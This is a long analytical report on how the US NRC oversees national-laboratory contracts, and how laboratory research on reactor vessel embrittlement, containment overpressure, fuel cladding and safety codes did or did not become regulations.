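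Only the project manager may give the laboratory *technical direction*, which must be in writing. Technical direction includes interpreting a specification, approving an approach and shifting effort between tasks. It may not add work or change the cost. An NRC reviewer who wants Sandia to run one more calculation therefore has to ask the project manager. If the calculation lies outside the order, the project manager has to ask the contracting officer.

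The NRC has more control over who does the work. Under the standard terms, the laboratory must notify the NRC if a key scientist will be unavailable for more than 30 working days, and the NRC may approve or reject the replacement. If the laboratory cannot find a suitable one soon enough, the NRC may end the project. These terms help the NRC keep track of particular experts, but the NRC cannot use them to make a laboratory keep a team together between orders.

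By the 20th of each month, the laboratory reports what it did, what it spent and what has gone wrong. The project manager checks the report against nine questions. One is whether the quality of the work is acceptable, and most of the others concern schedule, spending, travel, property and software. The project manager will see at once from this review that a report is late, but may not notice that one is wrong without understanding the subject well.

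The project manager therefore needs to know roughly what a competent specialist would do. Before the work starts, the manager has to judge whether the laboratory's method, staff and hours suit the question. During the work, the NRC can ask for interim reports, including predictions the laboratory makes before a test. Comparing a prediction with the result is a good way to check whether a model works, but only if someone at the NRC can tell a serious error from a trivial one.

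When the NRC lacks that knowledge, the directive allows the project manager to specify the outcome and let the laboratory propose the method. This is a sensible way to buy many services, but less so for regulatory research, because the choice of method can decide the answer. In 1974 the Senate committee wanted research managers who would make such judgements about method.

### Who owns and publishes the results

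Sandia normally sends the NRC a draft report. The project manager collects comments from NRC staff, and Sandia then delivers a revised final version. The most formal product is a NUREG/CR report, a contractor's report in the NRC's own numbered series. Much of the other work is reported in technical letter reports, which NRC offices must make public unless they contain proprietary, classified or otherwise sensitive information. Formal reports may not include proposals for more work.

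Under the 2016 Oak Ridge agreement, the NRC owns all documents and materials the laboratory produces, and the laboratory may not use or sell them without written permission. Under the Sandia agreement, researchers may publish in journals or speak at conferences only after the project manager and another NRC official have approved the text.

These terms only partly prevent the kind of censorship that Curtis Haire described at Idaho. The NRC still reads the draft first and can object to it. Its form for rating Sandia's performance also gives the laboratory some reason to be agreeable. The technical section covers whether Sandia reviewed the right documents and how well it handled the NRC's comments, and a laboratory earns the top mark for handling comments by resolving or incorporating the major ones in one round. Neither item covers whether the analysis was correct. But Sandia can resolve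 a comment by explaining why it is wrong, and the duty to release final reports makes a bad result harder to suppress than it was in 1971.

### The 2010 audit

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010) describes how NRC offices applied an earlier version of these rules. In July 2009 the NRC had 186 active agreements with the laboratories, worth about $365 million. The Office of Research held 119, worth $151 million. The Office of New Reactors, which handled applications for new plants, held only 11, but they were worth $147 million. The laboratories' licensing work may therefore have been worth nearly as much as their research.

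Auditors interviewed staff across the agency and reviewed the files for a random sample of 37 of its 186 agreements. The files contained 38 justifications for using a laboratory, because one file held two. The auditors judged 20 of these weak or inadequate, and the true share across all the agreements was probably between about 38% and 67%. In 32 of the 37 files, they found no record of why the office had preferred a laboratory to a commercial firm. They were more satisfied with the conflict-of-interest checks, which 35 of the files recorded.

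Some of the weak justifications overstated the need for a laboratory. One office wrote that a laboratory should examine a piece of a salvaged reactor vessel head because it had a shielded workshop and could analyse metals, although other organisations could do that as well. Another claimed that only a laboratory could survey the latest instrumentation technology. Others cited the need for proprietary information, which companies routinely share under confidentiality agreements.

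To test the claims of uniqueness, the auditors described 18 kinds of work to executives at a private research organisation, who said they could do 12 of them. The 12 included maintaining two databases and compiling an annual report to Congress on safety trends, but also analysing how casks of spent fuel would behave. This is weak evidence, since the executives had an interest in saying yes. The auditors accepted that the answers didn't prove the organisation could meet the NRC's specific needs, but thought they showed that the NRC should have seriously considered firms like this one.

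The auditors blamed unclear guidance, offices that did not record their reasoning, and a lack of outside review. The NRC required a check from outside the originating office only for agreements above $1 million, which left out 146 of the 186. The auditors also found that the NRC never received the results of laboratory cost audits, because the 1998 memorandum did not provide for it. Eight audit reports by the Energy Department's inspector general had identified about $11 million in questioned or unresolved costs, but nobody could tell how much of that concerned NRC work.

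Five of the seven recommendations dealt with the choice of a laboratory. The auditors wanted offices to consider commercial sources, record their reasons in full and submit every justification to the contracts division. They also called for interim guidance and a timetable for better market research. In the other two recommendations, they asked the NRC to arrange with the Energy Department to receive audit reports, and to give its international office written authority for agreements it was already signing. NRC managers agreed with all the findings and recommendations.

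### What the NRC changed

The main reform took several years. Under the January 2012 version of the directive (NRC, 2012), directors of the offices requesting the work still approved the justifications and issued the orders. By 2017, contracting officers had both powers.

| | Directive of 2007, which the auditors examined | Directive of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the justification | The office that wants the work | A contracting officer |
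| Market research | A public notice if reasonable doubt remains about commercial firms | Required, with the results in the justification |
| Grounds for using a laboratory | Five | Six, including the upkeep of capabilities for a national emergency |
| Follow-on work | Earlier knowledge can justify it | Earlier knowledge can justify it only after enough market research |

The NRC therefore adopted the most important recommendations, at least in its written rules. It may have acted on audit reports, but it did not replace the 1998 memorandum, which the auditors thought inadequate and which the directive still implements. The change in rules also does not show that fewer orders went to laboratories by habit. Contracting officers can see whether a justification is complete, but they may have to take a project manager's word that nobody else has the right skills. A fair test would be to repeat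 the 2010 sample with agreements signed since 2017.

### Buying without competition

The NRC places most of its laboratory work without competing bids. Competition would make little sense for some of this work. Sandia has maintained MELCOR for decades, and the NRC would have to pay a new contractor to learn the code first. A commercial bidder also cannot be expected to build a research reactor for one set of tests.

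This continuity leaves the NRC with little to compare a laboratory's charges against. Its main check is its own cost estimate, and for standardised services the project manager may base that estimate on what the same laboratory charged before. If the old price was too high, the new estimate will be too. The auditors concluded that the NRC might be missing savings, but they did not estimate how much.

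The NRC can also threaten to move work elsewhere, since under the Sandia agreement a laboratory that misses deadlines may lose later task orders. That threat is credible for a database that several firms could run, but much less so for MELCOR. It also weakens over time, because a laboratory's earlier knowledge is a reason to give it more work, and each order it completes adds to that knowledge. A reasonable policy would be to keep placing work on long-lived codes and rare facilities directly with the laboratories, and to invite bids for surveys, databases and routine calculations.

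Competition would also help reveal conflicts of interest, since rival bidders have a motive to point out each other's. The NRC acknowledges in the directive that only the laboratory and the Energy Department can help it find a laboratory's conflicts. But private firms are not automatically more independent. The executives thought their organisation could do the NRC's work partly because it had already done similar work for a private spent-fuel storage facility, and the NRC regulates the storage of spent fuel.

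## Experiments that check what the industry claims

The NRC can most easily justify giving a laboratory work without competition when the laboratory can run a test that nobody else would. Three long research programmes of this kind dealt with the steel vessel that holds the core, the concrete building around the reactor, and the cladding of used fuel rods. The vessel research, much of it at Oak Ridge, led to two rules. Sandia's work on buildings led to none, and Argonne's work on cladding led to a 2014 proposal that is not yet final.

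### How an old reactor vessel could crack

Emergency cooling works only if the reactor vessel can still hold water, so a plant has no good way to cool the core if the vessel splits beside it. The steel is tough when new, but neutrons from the core make it more brittle over decades.

Warm vessel steel stretches and tears slowly, while cold steel can crack in a fraction of a second, like glass. The steel changes from one behaviour to the other over a range of temperatures, and radiation shifts that range upward. The water in a running reactor is at about 600°F (315°C), so even an old vessel is normally well above the range, but sudden cooling can put it in danger of cracking.

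The NRC's *Technical Basis for Revision of the Pressurized Thermal Shock (PTS) Screening Limit*, published in 2007, explains how that could happen. A pipe breaks or a valve sticks open, the pressure falls, and safety pumps inject the cooling water that the AEC's critics wanted to be sure would reach the fuel. That water may be close to outdoor temperature. The inside of the vessel wall cools, but the hot metal behind it keeps it from shrinking, which puts the surface under tension. If a stuck valve then closes and the operators do not throttle the pumps in time, the pressure can climb back to about 2,500 pounds per square inch (17 megapascals) and strain the whole thickness of the wall. Engineers call this *pressurized thermal shock*. The wall will crack only if it also has a large enough flaw in a brittle place.

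Engineers describe the state of the steel by its *reference temperature*, which marks where the brittle range lies. The standard curve for resistance to cracking, or fracture toughness, is:

K = 33.2 + 2.806 × exp[0.02 × (T − R + 100)]

Here T is the temperature of the steel at the flaw and R is the reference temperature, both in °F. K is in ksi√in, the usual American unit. The steel has a toughness of about 186 at 100°F above its reference temperature, about 54 at the reference temperature, and about 36 at 100°F below it. The first 100°F of cooling therefore reduces its toughness by about 70%.

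Licensees keep capsules of small steel samples inside the vessel, and from time to time they remove some and break them to see how far the steel has changed. The NRC's formula for the reference temperature adds a shift and a safety margin to the value the steel had when new:

shift = C × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log f)

C depends mainly on the copper and nickel in the steel, and f is the neutron dose in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre. Suppose a hypothetical plate had an initial reference temperature of 10°F, with C at 150 and a margin of 34°F. If f reaches 2 after 40 years, the shift is 178°F and the reference temperature is 222°F. If f reaches 3 after 60 years, the shift is 194°F and the reference temperature is 238°F. The extra 20 years add only about 15°F, but that can take a plant already near a limit past it.

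### Breaking thick steel at Oak Ridge

The AEC began a programme on thick ("heavy-section") steel at Oak Ridge in the late 1960s, and the NRC inherited it. A crack in a thick wall can start to spread at a load that a thin piece of the same steel would survive, because the surrounding metal keeps the steel at the crack's tip from stretching. The samples in the licensees' capsules are only about two inches long, so researchers had to break larger pieces.

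Oak Ridge ran three series of tests. In the first, researchers cut cracks into thick-walled test vessels and raised the pressure until the vessels failed. In the thermal-shock experiments, they suddenly chilled cracked, unpressurized steel cylinders. In the pressurized thermal-shock experiments, which followed in the 1980s, they applied cold and pressure together.

In one thermal-shock experiment, the crack ran through 95% of the wall and then stopped. The metal deeper in the wall was better at stopping the crack because it was still warm, and in a real vessel it would also have received less radiation. When the system is under pressure, the stress stays high all the way through the wall, and the NRC concluded that almost every crack that starts will then go through. A valve that sticks open and later closes can therefore be as dangerous as a large broken pipe, although the pipe cools the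 vessel faster.

The NRC used all three series to check the fracture theory in its calculations.

### The limits of 1985

Commercial plants had 32 events before 1982 that could have led to this kind of shock. Meanwhile, samples from the capsules were showing that some vessel steels became brittle with use. In 1982 the NRC's staff set out a technical basis for a limit, and in July 1985 the agency adopted the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.61.

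Under that section, the reference temperature may not exceed 270°F (132°C) in plates, forgings and welds that run up and down the vessel. The limit is 300°F (149°C) for welds that run around it, because pressure inside a cylinder pulls twice as hard on a lengthwise crack as on one that goes around. A licensee that expects to exceed a limit must reduce the neutron dose to the wall, heat-treat the vessel to restore the steel, or convince the NRC that the plant is safe anyway.

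The NRC chose the temperatures to keep the chance of a crack through the vessel wall below five in a million per reactor per year. The rule applies to pressurized-water reactors, the more common type in the US, which has a little over 60 of them. If 60 vessels were all exactly at the limit, one would crack through about every 3,300 years on average.

Studies of three plants, which Oak Ridge reported in 1985 and 1986, suggested that the limits were stricter than necessary. Even at 270°F, each plant's calculated frequency was below five in a million. The NRC left the rule unchanged. The owners of Yankee Rowe, a small plant in Massachusetts, used a risk calculation to argue that it could run beyond the limit, but they failed to persuade the NRC staff, and the plant closed in the early 1990s. After that, every licensee that expected trouble meeting the limits reduced the neutron dose or sought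 an exemption based on new technology. Some rearranged their fuel so that fewer neutrons reached the vessel wall, which can make a plant more expensive to run. Ten plants were still expected to end their first 40 years within 20°F of a limit, three of them within 2°F.

### How the NRC loosened the limits

In 1999 the Office of Research began a new study. The staff thought the 1982 calculations were too crude and exaggerated the danger. Those calculations had grouped roughly 100,000 possible sequences of events into about ten. They had placed every flaw on the inner surface, where the shock is worst, and treated the whole vessel as if it were made of its most brittle material and had received the highest neutron dose found anywhere in it.

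The new study had three stages. Analysts first estimated how often each kind of accident would happen. Sandia and a commercial firm, Science Applications International Corporation, worked on this stage, and *PRA Procedures and Uncertainty for PTS Analysis* (Whitehead and Kolaczkowski, 2010) documents it. A safety code, RELAP5, then calculated the temperature and pressure at the vessel wall during each accident. Finally, an Oak Ridge program called FAVOR (Fracture Analysis of Vessels, Oak Ridge) calculated whether the vessel would crack.

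FAVOR simulates a vessel with randomly chosen flaws and steel properties and puts each flaw through each accident. At every moment of the accident, it compares the force driving the crack with the toughness of the steel at that spot. Repeating this for many simulated vessels gives the probability that a given accident will crack a vessel through. Suppose a valve sticks open and then closes again once in 1,000 reactor-years, and FAVOR finds that this cracks through the wall of one simulated vessel in 100,000. That accident then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 100 million per year, to the plant's frequency of through-wall cracks. The plant's total is the sum over all accidents.

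The NRC did this for Oconee 1 in South Carolina, Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania and Palisades in Michigan, which came from three manufacturers. Beaver Valley and Palisades had some of the most radiation-sensitive steel in commercial service. Even after 60 years, the average estimated frequency was no higher than two in 100 million per year, or 1/250 of the frequency tolerated since 1985. Nearly all the risk came from lengthwise flaws, because a crack going around the vessel tends to stop partway through the wall. Breaks in the steam lines contributed little, since boiling water on that side of the plant keeps the vessel at 212°F (100°C) or above.

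The Office of Research proposed lowering the tolerated frequency to one in a million, the guideline for a large early release of radioactivity. Many of the simulated accidents went no further than core damage, so the office could have argued for the core damage guideline of one in 100,000. It used the stricter guideline because its calculations of what happens after a vessel fails were uncertain. Even under the stricter guideline, plants with welded-plate vessels were at least 70°F below the new temperature limits at the end of their first 40 years.

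| | Section 50.61 (1985) | Section 50.61a (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated frequency of a crack through the wall | 5 in a million per reactor per year | 1 in a million per reactor per year |
| Temperature limits | 270°F, or 300°F for welds around the vessel | Limits for lengthwise welds, plates and welds around the vessel, applied in combination |
| Status | Compulsory | Optional alternative |

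*Recommended Screening Limits for Pressurized Thermal Shock (PTS)* (EricksonKirk and Dickson, 2010) gave the final recommendations. One author worked for the NRC and the other for Oak Ridge, and they finished the manuscript in March 2007. The NRC adopted section 50.61a in January 2010. A licensee that chooses to follow it must first inspect the vessel with ultrasound and show that its flaws are no worse than those the study assumed.

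There is some reason to be suspicious of this result. Before the study started, the staff believed it would "most likely provide strong justification for substantially relaxing these limits". Nobody could confirm a frequency of two in 100 million from operating experience either, so confidence in it depends on the models and the Oak Ridge tests behind them. But the NRC had a panel of outside experts review the work, and it chose vessels that were likely to do badly. It also warned that the new limits might not be cautious enough for walls 11 inches thick or more, which only the three Palo Verde reactors in Arizona have. I would put more weight on these precautions than on what the staff hoped to find.

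Both sections are still in force, but the current worry is that the NRC's formula may be wrong at high neutron doses. A tenfold increase in dose, from f = 1 to f = 10, raises the calculated shift by only 51%, and plants that run for 80 years will depend on that flat part of the curve. In March 2022 the staff recommended more testing of samples during long-term operation and a new dose formula for heavily irradiated vessels. Poehler (2026) was still updating industry on this work in June 2026, in *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking*.

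### A containment building tested to destruction

Engineers give a containment building a *design pressure* based on the accidents it must withstand. An accident that melts the fuel could raise the pressure above that level, and then it matters a great deal whether the building leaks slowly or bursts.

The NRC and the Nuclear Power Engineering Corporation of Japan paid for a joint programme at Sandia to test models of containment buildings. According to *Pretest Round Robin Analysis of 1:4-Scale Prestressed Concrete Containment Vessel Model*, there were two models, a steel one that Sandia tested in 1996 and one of prestressed concrete. In a prestressed building, taut steel cables squeeze the concrete so that it can resist pressure from inside, and a thin steel liner makes it gas-tight.

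The concrete model was a quarter-scale copy of the containment at an operating Japanese plant and stood 70 feet (21 metres) high, according to Sandia's announcement before the test. The Japanese corporation built it at Sandia between January 1997 and June 2000. During construction, Sandia fitted it with nearly 1,500 sensors to measure strain, movement and force (Hessheimer, 2003, *Functional and structural failure mode overpressurization tests*). Several groups calculated in advance how the model would behave, which tested their methods more strictly than explaining the result afterwards would have.

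Dameron, Rashid and Hessheimer report in *Posttest Analysis of a 1:4-Scale Prestressed Concrete Containment Vessel Model* that pressure tests began in July 2000 and ended with a test to failure that September.

| | Approximate pressure above atmospheric | Multiple of design pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Design pressure | 0.39 megapascals (57 psi) | 1 |
| Leak through the torn liner, September 2000 | 1.0 megapascals (140 psi) | 2.5 |
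| Rupture, November 2001 | 1.4 megapascals (205 psi) | 3.6 |

In the September test, the concrete cracked, the liner tore and gas leaked out so quickly that Sandia could not raise the pressure enough to break the structure. For the second test, engineers filled most of the model with water, which left much less gas to pump in, and raised the pressure until the cables and concrete failed.

A building of this kind would therefore probably leak well before it burst, and the leak would relieve some of the pressure. But Sandia raised the pressure slowly and at ordinary temperatures. The heat of a real accident could weaken the liner and the seals around doors and pipes, and burning hydrogen could raise the pressure almost instantly. The test provides good evidence about slow overpressure but much less about other ways a containment could fail.

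The programme was meant to compare calculations with a real structure, and the NRC could then use such calculations in its studies of severe accidents. It was not meant to change the design-pressure requirement, and it did not. *Overpressurization Test of a 1:4-Scale Prestressed Concrete Containment Vessel Model* (Hessheimer, Klamerus and colleagues, 2003), a formal NRC contractor report, gives the full results. In 2010 the NRC issued guidance on calculating how much pressure a containment can take beyond its design pressure.

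### Cladding from used fuel

The 1973 limits on cladding, 2200°F (1204°C) and oxidation through 17% of its thickness, came from tests on fresh metal. By the mid-1990s, companies were running fuel to about twice the *burnup* (energy produced per ton of fuel) that the AEC had expected when it wrote the rule. The cladding on high-burnup fuel has spent years corroding in hot water, so the original tests could not show how it would behave in an accident.

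The NRC has sponsored research on this at Argonne since 1997. *Test Plan for High-Burnup Fuel Behavior Under Loss-of-Coolant Accident Conditions*, by Chung, Neimark and Kassner, begins with the concern that corrosion, hydrogen and radiation damage might make used cladding weaker than the limits assumed. In August 1998 the NRC issued a notice provisionally advising licensees to subtract the corrosion built up in normal operation from the 17% limit. This was a judgement, since nobody had direct data.

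Argonne's researchers tested fresh cladding, fresh cladding loaded with hydrogen to imitate use, and cladding from rods that had been in commercial reactors. They heated pieces in steam, cooled them, and checked whether rings about 8 millimetres long could still deform without cracking. *Cladding Embrittlement During Postulated Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (Billone, Yan and colleagues, 2008) reported the full results in July 2008. Two months earlier, Brian Sheron, then director of the Office of Research, had summarised them for the NRC offices that license reactors in *Technical Basis for Revision of Embrittlement Criteria in 10 CFR 50.46* (Sheron, 2008).

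Fresh cladding became brittle at between 16% and 20% oxidation, depending on the batch, so the old 17% limit was about right for it. One older type of Zircaloy became brittle at about 16% when fresh but at about 8% after high burnup, so a high-burnup rod of that type could meet the limit in an accident and still be brittle.

Oxygen makes the cladding brittle, and hydrogen from years of corrosion speeds up the process. The amount of hydrogen in the cladding therefore predicts embrittlement better than corrosion thickness, the measure used in the 1998 notice. The researchers found no effect from the particular alloy, but manufacturing details such as surface finish made a difference. They also confirmed that in high-burnup rods oxygen enters the cladding from the inside, because the fuel pellets have bonded to it. Tens of minutes at somewhat lower temperatures can break up the cladding's protective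 oxide and let in much more hydrogen.

Sheron recommended that the NRC keep the 2200°F limit but set a lower oxidation limit for cladding that contains more hydrogen. He also recommended a time limit to prevent the oxide from breaking up. The evidence was limited because Argonne had few used specimens and could seldom repeat a test, although the results followed smooth trends. Old fuel also produces less heat than new fuel, so its cladding might not get as hot in an accident. That could offset some of the loss in strength, but the experiments did not measure how much.

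### The rule that did not arrive

In March 2003 the commissioners approved a plan to revise the cladding limits, and by 2008 the staff believed they had enough evidence. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed that the research was excellent, and told the commissioners in 2005 that the requirements had "needed updating for 20 years". But the committee wanted a rule that required only that the core stay coolable and left the details for zirconium cladding to guidance. The staff replied that guidance is not legally enforceable, so the rule itself needed enforceable criteria.

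The NRC proposed the rule, section 50.46c, in March 2014, and its staff sent the commissioners a draft final version in 2016, but it did not become final. Meanwhile, the NRC has taken up a related problem. In April 2006, the Halden reactor in Norway tested a rod with much higher burnup than the NRC allows. More than 40% of the rod's fuel turned nearly to powder, and much of it escaped through a split in the cladding. Sheron thought the NRC's burnup limit was probably low enough to prevent this.

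Companies now want higher limits. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* dates the NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, to 1 July 2026. The rule includes requirements on fuel that breaks up and escapes, but its summary of the fuel provisions does not mention hydrogen or the 17% limit. Licensees could also propose alternatives to fixed numerical limits, which might let some use hydrogen-based limits and others argue for looser ones. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said he expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

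### Which findings became rules, and how fast

| | Effect on the rules | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel, first round | New limits | 3 years from the staff's technical basis (1982) to the rule (1985) |
| Vessel, second round | Looser optional limits | 11 years from the start of the study (1999) to the rule (2010) |
| Containment | None | Not applicable |
| Cladding | Tighter limits proposed | 29 years since the research began (1997), 18 since the main results (2008), no final rule |

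The second round of vessel research helped licensees, and the NRC turned its findings into a rule within three years of the main report. The cladding findings, which would have cost licensees money, have still not become a rule. The industry's interests may explain part of this difference, but the two rules also had very different requirements. Section 50.61a is optional, so no plant had to do anything when the NRC adopted it. Section 50.46c would have required every plant to redo its accident calculations, for a danger that the lower heat of old fuel might partly offset.

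The NRC and its predecessor, the AEC, have also tightened rules quickly. The AEC imposed interim cooling criteria within months of the Semiscale tests, and the 1985 vessel limits took only three years. Besides laboratory results, the first case involved a public dispute in 1971, and the second involved a series of real cooling events before 1982. Argonne's finding had neither. Three cases can't prove much, but they suggest that laboratory evidence alone is not enough to tighten a rule promptly.

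It is less clear what the licensees could have found for themselves. Their containment tests could not show when a building would leak, because plants test only slightly above design pressure, less than half the pressure at which the Sandia model leaked. For reactor vessels, they had much of the data on their own steel, and Yankee Rowe's owners had attempted a risk calculation. But they lacked evidence from cracked walls of realistic thickness and a calculation the NRC trusted. The laboratories' independence helped the industry in this case, because the NRC accepted a favourable result from its own study after rejecting one from a licensee.

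Fuel companies could probably have discovered the cladding problem, since the used rods were theirs. They had reason to study new alloys, which they wanted to sell without applying for exemptions, but little reason to pay for tests that might halve the limit on fuel already in use. The NRC had a reason to pay for those tests, and Argonne could do them, but the NRC still needed the companies' cooperation. Sheron wrote that the next phase of the research depended on getting enough irradiated rods from the industry. Section 205 of the 1974 Act requires other federal agencies to help the NRC with research, but doesn't require fuel companies to supply rods.

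## Computer codes and risk studies made for the regulator

Oak Ridge, Sandia and Argonne could test only parts of a plant, so the NRC depends on computer codes to predict how a whole plant would behave. Since the early 1970s, the NRC and its predecessor have paid for their own codes, many written at national laboratories, and used them to check companies' calculations and estimate how dangerous the plants are.

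### Why the NRC repeats a company's calculation

Suppose a company calculates that a pipe break would heat its fuel cladding to 2050°F (1121°C), which is 150°F below the NRC's limit. An NRC reviewer can read the company's description of its method and compare the inputs with the plant's drawings. That would catch a wrong pipe diameter, but it might miss a programming error or a steam flow formula that doesn't suit the design. If the reviewer models the plant with a different code and gets 2030°F, such mistakes are less likely. If the result is 2300°F, either one of the calculations is wrong or they use different assumptions, and the reviewer has a reason to question the company.

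The NRC calls this *confirmatory analysis*. No regulation defines the term or requires the analysis, as NRC (2019) noted in a draft plan for the codes it would need for new kinds of reactor. Reviewers are supposed to consider it when a design has features the NRC has never approved, when the safety margin is small or uncertain, or when the company departs from an accepted method. They may also vary one input at a time to find out which inputs matter. The company's calculation remains the "analysis of record", on which the licence is based, and the NRC uses its own result only to decide whether to accept the company's.

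Working on codes also trains the NRC's staff, who otherwise risk relying on a laboratory's judgment. The NRC thinks developing and running codes is probably the most efficient way for staff to learn how a plant responds to an accident. In some cases, that experience has made it easier for them to review a company's calculation without repeating it.

### What the main codes calculate

| Code | What it calculates | Main developer |
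|---|---|---|
| RELAP5 | Pressure, temperature and flow of water and steam when a reactor loses coolant or has another upset | Idaho |
| TRACE | The same, but in up to three dimensions | NRC |
| SCALE | Nuclear physics, including whether a chain reaction can start, what radioactive materials the fuel contains and how much heat they give off | Oak Ridge |
| MELCOR | How a core melts, whether the containment holds and what escapes | Sandia |
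| MACCS | Where the escaped material goes, and its effects on health, land and the economy | Sandia |
| SAPHIRE | The probability that combinations of failures will cause an accident | Idaho |

Analysts often use several codes in sequence. SCALE calculates how much radioactive material is in the fuel, MELCOR how much of it escapes, and MACCS the doses people receive. SAPHIRE calculates the probability that the accident will happen.

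To use RELAP5 or TRACE, an analyst divides the reactor vessel and pipes into many small volumes and sets the starting conditions in each. At each small time step, the code calculates how much water, steam and heat pass between neighbouring volumes. Its basic equations come from the laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Those laws don't give the rate at which steam cools a hot rod, or how much rising steam holds back falling water, so the code uses formulas fitted to experiments for these. The designers were wrong about this kind of behaviour in Semiscale, where steam kept the emergency water away from the core.

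According to the NRC's *Computer Codes* web page, last updated in August 2025, the agency designed TRACE to combine and extend RELAP5 and two older codes, and will stop actively maintaining RELAP5 as more people move to TRACE. MELCOR uses simplified formulas for many processes so that it runs quickly. The laboratories no longer write all of the NRC's codes, since the agency worked with two commercial firms on the program that replaced Oak Ridge's FAVOR in 2024.

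### Testing a code against experiments

To *validate* a code, analysts use it to model a test apparatus rather than a power plant, then compare its predictions with the instrument readings. If the predicted water level falls too soon, for example, they look for the formula responsible. Some analysts make their predictions before they see the data, as several groups did for Sandia's concrete containment test.

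Foreign organisations do part of this work, testing the NRC's codes and reporting errors in return for access to them. The NRC publishes their reports in a series. Some compared RELAP5 with two small-break experiments at Idaho's Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, and with a European experiment in which the break was 3% the size of a main pipe. Others compared a forerunner of TRACE with accidental valve closures at Ringhals, a Swedish power station. The Ringhals events are useful because they happened at full scale, but they were mild.

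No one has full-scale data for the kind of serious accident the codes are meant to cover. Analysts check the codes against fairly small experiments and extrapolate. They have less data for accidents that melt the fuel than for accidents in which emergency cooling works, because melting experiments are harder to do. NRC staff wrote that the agency does not normally use its codes beyond the conditions for which it has data. Where data are scarce, analysts vary the uncertain inputs or assume the worst plausible value.

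If the only relevant test is the manufacturer's, the NRC's code and the company's will both rely on it, so having its own code doesn't give the NRC separate evidence. This has become more likely as funding has tightened. The 2019 plan relied heavily on data from foreign organisations, the Energy Department and the companies themselves. A year later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised the Office of Research to spend less effort producing data and more on specifying what applicants must provide.

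### Checking the NuScale design

The American company NuScale Power asked the NRC to certify a small reactor that cools itself without pumps. The reactor vessel sits inside a steel containment, which stands in a pool of water. If the reactor loses coolant, steam escapes into the containment, condenses on the cold wall and runs back into the vessel. The design was new to the NRC and no plant of its kind had operated, so it met the usual criteria for a confirmatory calculation.

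NuScale analysed the accidents with its own version of a code in Idaho's RELAP5 family, and the NRC's staff used TRACE. An analyst modelling such an accident needs the sizes of the valves and vessels, the heat from the fuel, the temperature of the pool, and a formula for how fast steam condenses on the containment wall. The most important results are whether the core stays under water and whether the pressure stays within the containment's limit.

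The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the NRC's chairman in its *Biennial Review and Evaluation of NRC Safety Research Program* (2020) that independent tools such as TRACE had "provided confidence" in the company's analyses. The two sets of results must have agreed well enough to satisfy the reviewers, but the letter gave no figures for the difference, so it is weak evidence of how closely they agreed. Two codes with some common ancestry may also agree partly because they share formulas.

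The NRC approved the design in 2020 and certified it in January 2023, but left open whether the steam generator tubes could withstand an unstable, oscillating flow, including the method of calculating it. A company that wants to build the certified design has to settle that question in its own application. When the NRC doubts a calculation, it can therefore narrow its approval instead of rejecting the whole design.

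### Calculating a risk in two steps

A confirmatory calculation starts from an accident that someone has specified. In a *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts also ask which accidents could happen and how often. They start with an event such as a loss of electric power and draw two branches at each safety system, one where it works and one where it fails. For each system, they work backwards to the valve failures, pump failures and human errors that could make it fail.

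The AEC began the first large study of this kind for commercial reactors in 1972, under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His team applied methods from the Defense Department and NASA to Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which had the largest reactors of their types that were about to start operating. In 1975 the team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, which was higher than people had thought. It found that small leaks and ordinary upsets were more likely to cause a melt than the break of a large pipe, the accident that had occupied the cooling hearing for a year and a half.

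The January 2012 draft of the NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* gives later figures for Peach Bottom that show how a risk estimate is put together. They are for a long *station blackout*, the loss of all alternating-current power.

1. The chance that this blackout will damage the core is about 3 in a million per reactor per year.
2. If that happens and nobody manages to stop it, the average person within 10 miles has about a 9 in 100,000 chance of dying of cancer as a result.

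Multiplying the two (3 × 10⁻⁶ × 9 × 10⁻⁵) gives about 3 in 10 billion per year. A faster blackout, in which the batteries or other backup cooling also fail at the start, is more than twice as dangerous to the average neighbour, at 2 in 10,000, but it is a tenth as likely, so it adds about a fifth as much risk.

The NRC advised caution about any estimated risk below one in 10 million per year, since an accident the analysts left out could easily matter more. Most of the cancer estimates also assume that harm is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. If doses below the normal background do no harm, the estimates fall by a factor of about 3 for the larger releases and 100 for the smaller ones.

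### Surry and Peach Bottom, 1982 to 2012

In 1982 Sandia did only the second of these steps. The NRC had asked it for guidance on where to put future reactors, so Sandia assumed the same five releases of radioactive material at each of 91 sites, regardless of the plant there. In the worst of these, the core is badly damaged and every safety system and the containment fail after an hour and a half. This method was reasonable for comparing sites but poor for estimating what would happen at a particular plant.

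Sandia calculated that the worst release would cause an average of 92 early deaths at Peach Bottom and 45 at Surry across different kinds of weather. Congressman Edward Markey obtained the results for the worst weather and released them with the Union of Concerned Scientists. Lyman (2011), in *NRC Study Shows the Serious Consequences of a Fukushima-Type Accident*, gives the average number of later cancer deaths within 500 miles of Peach Bottom as 2,800 and the peak as 37,000.

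The next study, published in 1990 and usually called NUREG-1150, revisited both steps. It covered five plants, and Sandia did much of the analysis. Unlike Rasmussen's team, the analysts explicitly included fires and earthquakes in their totals for Surry and Peach Bottom. They also asked panels of experts to estimate uncertain quantities, and gave ranges instead of single numbers. The NRC published a draft in 1987 and changed the analysis after heavy outside review. Reviewers of a second draft, in 1989, were generally positive and wanted the final report published soon.

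For accidents that began inside the plant, the analysts estimated the chance of core damage at 4.0 in 100,000 per year for Surry and 0.45 in 100,000 for Peach Bottom. Station blackout was the largest contributor to these figures at both plants. Fires and earthquakes added 2.6 in 100,000 at Surry and 2.3 in 100,000 at Peach Bottom. An analysis limited to equipment failures and operator errors would have missed more than 80% of the estimated risk of core damage at Peach Bottom.

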